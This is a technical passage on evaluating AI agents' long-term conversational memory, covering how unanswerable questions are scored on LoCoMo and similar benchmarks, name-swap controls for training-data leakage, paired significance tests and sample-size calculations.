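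A more serious problem is that a system can score well on the adversarial questions by losing the conversation history. Kyrkewood applied the rule to the truncated conversations, which had lost most of their older text. Truncation scored between 72% and 86% on those questions, depending on the conversation, but only 17% on the other four categories.

Kyrkewood left the category out of the main results for this reason. Including it raises the overall score from 17.1% to 30.5% for truncation, and from 23.8% to 34.7% for a method that summarises older text. These totals imply that truncation scored about 77% on the adversarial questions and the summarising method about 72%, so the method that retained less information did better on them.

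Many other papers from 2026 also drop the category, which leaves 1,540 questions. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) calls this the "standard evaluation protocol". *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) uses the same 1,540 questions, and *HEAMS* (2026) doesn't score the adversarial questions either. *MemForest* (2026) notes that the public test scripts for the memory systems Mem0 and EverMemOS skip them, so researchers who use those scripts may drop the category without deciding to.

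*Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the adversarial questions. Most of the systems it compares don't support them, and they mainly test whether a system can detect that a query is unanswerable, which the paper distinguishes from memory. The second reason isn't very convincing, because a system has to remember who ran the race to notice that the question about it names the wrong person. Dropping the category also removes the main penalty for guessing, since a wrong answer in the other four categories scores no lower than "I don't know".

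Keeping the category but publishing only a total score doesn't solve the problem, as three imaginary agents illustrate. The first always says "I don't know". The second never does, and answers 70% of the answerable questions correctly. The third is more careful and gets 60% of the answerable questions and 90% of the unanswerable ones right. The last three columns show their total scores on each benchmark.

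| Agent | Answerable | Unanswerable | LoCoMo | GroupChat-Bench | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "I don't know" | 0% | 100% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Never says "I don't know" | 70% | 0% | 54.3% | 56.0% | 65.8% |
| Careful | 60% | 90% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 61.8% |

The agent that always abstains gets a perfect score on the unanswerable questions without using any memory. The ranking of the other two agents depends on the benchmark. The careful agent scores higher on LoCoMo and GroupChat-Bench, where at least a fifth of the questions are unanswerable, but lower on LongMemEval, where only 6% are. It would also score lower on LoCoMo's 1,540 ordinary questions alone. Researchers therefore need to report separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. MemForest does this for LoCoMo, and gives every system the same strict prompt for the 446 adversarial questions.

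It also helps to report how often an agent says "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. An agent that declines 85% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the answerable ones can mostly tell them apart. If it declines 85% and 80%, it says "I don't know" to most questions of both kinds, so its high score on the unanswerable ones is no evidence that it checked the history or held back what it knew from training.

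## Designing a control and reading its result

A tester can withhold the history, supply the exact evidence or rename the characters. Each of these controls alone leaves several explanations for the scores open. Running all three on the same questions can rule out more of them, because the explanations predict different patterns of scores.

### One experiment with nine conditions

The combined experiment crosses three kinds of access to the conversation history with three sets of names. The agent has no history, the history its memory system retrieves, or oracle memory. The characters have their original names, new names or swapped names. The tester asks the same questions in all nine conditions, at the same points in the story and with the options in the same order.

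The *DialSim* simulator drew a random question for each session every time it ran, so two name settings could differ in their questions as well as their names. It is better to draw the questions once and then apply each set of names to both the questions and the script.

In their 2026 results, Kim and colleagues cover five of the nine conditions. They tested all three sets of names with the memory systems, but only new names in the no-history and oracle conditions. The other four conditions would take little work to add, since none requires building a memory.

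Three differences between scores summarise the results. Leakage is the no-history score minus the score expected from chance. Familiarity gain is what the agent gains from the original names, and conflict cost is what it loses when the names are swapped, both measured against new names:

$$L = S_{\text{no history}} - S_{\text{chance}}, \qquad G = S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{new}}, \qquad C = S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{swapped}}.$$

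Leakage depends on which names the tester uses. On GroupChat-Bench, it was between 1.4 and 12.3 points with new names and would probably be higher with the original names. Swapped names could make it negative, because a model that remembers the show would choose answers that are now wrong.

The tester can calculate gain and cost for each kind of access to the history, and comparing these values is often more useful than looking at any one alone. In a hypothetical example, three agents answer five-option questions, all of them answerable. Their retriever finds the evidence for 75% of the questions, and they guess when they have no other basis for an answer.

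- The gap-filler remembers 20% of the show's answers under the original names and uses them only when it has no evidence.
- The overrider remembers just as much, but on 5% of the questions for which it has evidence, it gives the remembered answer anyway.
- The confused reader knows nothing about the show, but mixes up the swapped characters on 5% of the questions for which it has evidence.

Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers with original, new and swapped names, in that order. For simplicity, we assume that the agents recognise nothing under the new names and that the remembered answer is always among the options.

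| Agent | No history | Retrieved history | Oracle memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filler | 36 / 20 / 16 | 84 / 80 / 79 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Overrider | 36 / 20 / 16 | 84 / 80 / 75 | 100 / 100 / 95 |
| Confused reader | 20 / 20 / 20 | 80 / 80 / 76 | 100 / 100 / 95 |

All three agents have a conflict cost when they use the retrieved history. Oracle memory removes this cost for the gap-filler because the history it receives no longer has gaps. The overrider and the confused reader still lose five points with oracle memory, but their no-history scores differ because, of the two, only the overrider learned about the show in training. A real agent is harder to classify, since it may have learned about the show and also be confused by the swapped names.

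### Mem0 and GroupChat-Mem

For two of the memory systems that Kim and colleagues tested, the name results give these values in percentage points:

| Memory system | Familiarity gain | Conflict cost | Original minus swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| GroupChat-Mem | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Mem0 looks much like the gap-filler, whose gain should be about four times its loss. Mem0's gain of 4.3 would then predict a loss of about 1.1, close to the measured 1.3. GroupChat-Mem's gain of 1.8 would predict a loss of about 0.5, but its measured loss is also 1.8. The model behind Mem0 may use the show to fill gaps, while the model behind GroupChat-Mem may sometimes use the show instead of the history.

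The data are too noisy to support that conclusion. Kim and colleagues give no error bars for the name comparison, but they do report the standard deviation of scores over three runs of *Friends* with new names, which was 1.2 points for Mem0 and 1.5 for GroupChat-Mem. If scores in the other name settings vary as much, a gain or drop has a standard error of about 1.0 point for Mem0 and 1.2 for GroupChat-Mem.

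Mem0's gain is about four standard errors from zero, so it is probably real, although a standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. The other three values are less than two standard errors from zero. The two gains differ by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Gain and cost both depend on the new-names score, so if that score is too low by chance, the gain looks too large and the cost too small. If Mem0's new-names score were 1.5 points too low, for example, its true gain and cost would both be 2.8, an even split like GroupChat-Mem's. The difference between the original-names and swapped-names scores doesn't depend on the new-names score, but it can't separate help from harm.

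Even if the contrast is real, it has several possible causes. One is that Mem0 may leave more gaps to fill. On *Friends* with new names, Mem0 averaged 68.3% and GroupChat-Mem averaged 73.4%, so Mem0 made about a fifth more errors. That difference in errors alone would raise a gain of 1.8 points only to about 2.1.

The prompts also differ. Mem0's prompt includes a warning against choosing "I don't know" too readily, which should encourage guesses, but it also includes an instruction to use only the provided memories.

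GroupChat-Mem's smaller gain does not prove that its answers depend less on training data, because knowledge that helps under both sets of names cancels out. A model that performs poorly overall can also show a small gain, as Llama 3.1 8B did in *MemoReason*.

### Rival explanations for a drop

A model may score lower on rephrased questions because it memorised the originals or because the new wording is less clear. Researchers often treat a lower score on altered questions as a measure of memorisation. *LastingBench* (2025), for example, attributes large drops after rephrasing to knowledge leakage and concludes that newer models such as Qwen3 have more leakage than older ones.

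The table lists five explanations for a drop after a name change and the results that each predicts.

| Explanation | The drop with oracle memory | Wrong answers | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the show | Disappears if recall only fills gaps, remains if it overrides the history | Cluster on the answer that is true in the show | The drop is larger for well-known facts than for obscure ones |
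| Retrieval fails more often | Disappears | More "I don't know" answers and scattered guesses | The evidence reaches the model less often after the change |
| The altered text is harder | Remains | Scattered | People who don't know the show also do worse |
| Pronouns no longer match the names | Remains | Cluster on facts about the wrong character | The drop disappears when only characters of the same sex swap names |
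| The model favours an option position | Remains if the options have moved | Cluster on one letter | The drop disappears when the right answer takes each position in turn |

Du and colleagues found that supplied text usually influences models less when it concerns familiar entities. If recall of training data is causing the errors, a swap should therefore produce more of them about Ross and Rachel's relationship than about a guest character's job.

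A drop in score can have more than one cause. For example, an embedding retriever might miss a scene because of the new names, and the model might then answer from its training data. Oracle memory would remove the whole drop, even though both failed retrieval and recall had contributed to it. Recording whether the evidence reached the model for each question would reveal such cases.

### Counting the kinds of wrong answers

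Two agents can lose the same number of points for different reasons. Suppose each question has five options: the correct answer, one that is true in the show, two that are false in both versions, and "I don't know". An agent answers 1,000 questions with swapped names and gets 200 wrong, choosing the show's answer 100 times, one of the two false options 40 times, and "I don't know" 60 times.

Judging by how often the agent chose the false options, about 20 of its choices of the show's answer were guesses, and guessing doesn't explain the other 80. Another agent might also make 200 errors but choose the show's answer 47 times, the two false options 93 times in total and "I don't know" 60 times. This agent has the same accuracy, but its errors show no sign of recall.

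The agent might choose the show's answer simply because it is a tempting option, and the new-names condition checks for this. "What is Monica's job?" with swapped names and "What is John's job?" with new names are both about the actor, and both can have "chef" as a wrong option. If the agent chooses "chef" for 2% of such questions about John but 10% of those about Monica, the name probably caused the difference.

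However, mismatched pronouns can cause the same error as recall. If Joey and Monica swap names but the script keeps the old pronouns, it calls the chef Joey but refers to her as "she". A model that matches "she" to Monica will answer that Monica is the chef, the same answer it would give if it were recalling the show. Wrong answers are therefore good evidence of recall only if the pronouns match the new names or the swapped characters have the same sex.

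The published name results for dialogue agents don't include these counts, but getting them for GroupChat-Bench may not require new runs. The agents answer with a single letter, so anyone with the saved answers and the name map could count how often the agents chose the show's answer when it was one of the options. The same counts would give the memorization ratio and the shortcut rate.

### Paired comparisons

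When the questions are the same in two conditions, a tester can compare them one by one. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose outcome changes. If $b$ questions are right with new names but wrong with swapped names, and $c$ questions change the other way, then for reasonably large numbers

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Suppose 355 of 2,364 questions change outcome, 201 from right to wrong and 154 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by two points and $z$ is about 2.5, so a change this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. With accuracy around 75%, a tester who compared only the two totals would get a $z$ of about 1.6 and couldn't rule out chance.

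Comparing each question with its renamed version reduces uncertainty by removing differences in difficulty between questions. Some questions are easy under any names and others are nearly impossible, so neither kind helps much in measuring the effect of the name change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" because it requires no extra questions. The software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) runs McNemar's test and similar comparisons from a table of individual answers.

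Some answers will change even if the names don't. Kim and colleagues ran their models at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions in paired comparisons. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore greatly reduce the noise.

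Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. The smallest difference that can be detected by comparing two models' total scores is about 11 points. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the score less representative. In a memory system, what a language model writes into the store also varies randomly. Repeating only the final answer does not average out this variation, so at least some repetitions should rebuild the memory too.

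A null test can show how large this noise is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. The equivalent for a name experiment is to run the new-names condition twice with different names, replacing Joey with John in one run and Peter in the other. If these runs differ by two points, a conflict effect of two points is not very convincing. Repeating the experiment with several sets of names would also show whether the result depends on one unlucky choice of names.

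### Questions from the same conversation

The usual formulas assume that each question provides independent evidence, but a system's answers to questions about the same conversation are often right or wrong together. If a memory system stores the wrong boyfriend for Rachel, it may get every question that depends on this fact wrong, even though it made only one mistake.

Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, correcting for related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The score was about as uncertain as one based on a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

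A simple way to allow for this is to resample whole conversations. The tester randomly draws as many conversations as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps all the questions from each, and recalculates the difference between conditions. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. The paired results for each question must stay together, but the agent doesn't have to answer anything again. *MemoReason* uses this method with documents in place of conversations.

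For *Friends*, episodes are a better resampling unit than scenes, because scenes from the same episode share a plot. The five seasons contain roughly 120 episodes. Even these are not fully independent, because relationships can continue for years and the agent has one memory for the entire story. LoCoMo usually has only ten conversations, so resampling them gives a very rough interval, however many questions each contains.

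Nine conditions also form 36 pairs, which is too many comparisons. At the 5% level, one or two pairs would differ significantly by chance even if the conditions had no effect. When Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models and corrected for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

Choosing leakage, familiarity gain and conflict cost as the quantities of interest in advance avoids most of this problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes another option, a single statistical model for all the scores. It estimates an average effect for each condition and lets each question or group of questions have its own difficulty. Mandujano Reyes designed it to compare language models, but it would also work for comparing name settings.

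### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the effect and on how many questions change outcome. For right-or-wrong answers, one per question in each condition, Miller's formula becomes approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, d}{\delta^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of questions that change outcome in either direction and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

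To detect a change of two points when 15% of the questions change outcome, a tester needs

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.15}{0.0004} = 2{,}940$$

paired questions. The 15% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. The error rates that *MemoReason* reports for matched questions imply that between 7% and 22% changed outcome when invented entities replaced the real ones, depending on the model. Across that range, the required number would run from about 1,400 to 4,300.

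One run of *Friends* asks one question in each of 788 sessions, only about a quarter of the target, and would detect a true two-point change only about 30% of the time. Three runs together have 2,364 questions and would detect it about 70% of the time if all the questions were independent. *The Office* has many more scenes, so two runs would provide about 4,700 questions.

Smaller effects take more data to detect. Detecting a 1.3-point drop from conflict, the value for Mem0, would take almost 7,000 questions. Comparing the gains of two memory systems also takes more data, because both gains are uncertain. If the two errors are independent, detecting a two-point difference between gains takes about 5,900 questions, twice as many as detecting a two-point gain.

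These numbers are too low if the questions are related. A set of 2,940 questions from 120 episodes would have about 25 per episode. Even a correlation of 0.02 between the changes within an episode would make the set only as informative as about 2,000 independent questions. Adding another show would then help more than adding questions about the same scenes.

A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the names have no effect. To support that conclusion, the tester should decide beforehand what counts as negligible, such as a change of less than one point, and check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Few existing tests are large enough for this.

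### Checklist for altering questions

- Change the names everywhere, including in anything the memory system has already stored. The team behind *LV-Eval* (2024), a benchmark of long documents, replaced chosen words throughout each text. Annotators then looked for conflicts and revised the replacements until none remained.
- Keep the text coherent. Pronouns, ages and family relations should fit the new names, and invented names should not belong to anyone the model may know. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), a model made up a band called The Echoes with a guitarist named Alex Chen, but the tested model knew a real band of that name with a different guitarist.
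- Verify the new answer key against the altered text. Applying the name changes to the old key can leave two correct options or none. At least two people reviewed each *MemoReason* text independently, and some questions still needed correcting later. If a language model scores the answers, people should check a sample of its decisions too.
- Have people who don't know the show answer a sample of the questions, with different people for the original and altered versions.
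- State which source the agent should trust. The instruction should be the same for every memory system and name setting, for example to answer according to the conversations the agent has observed and to say "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer.
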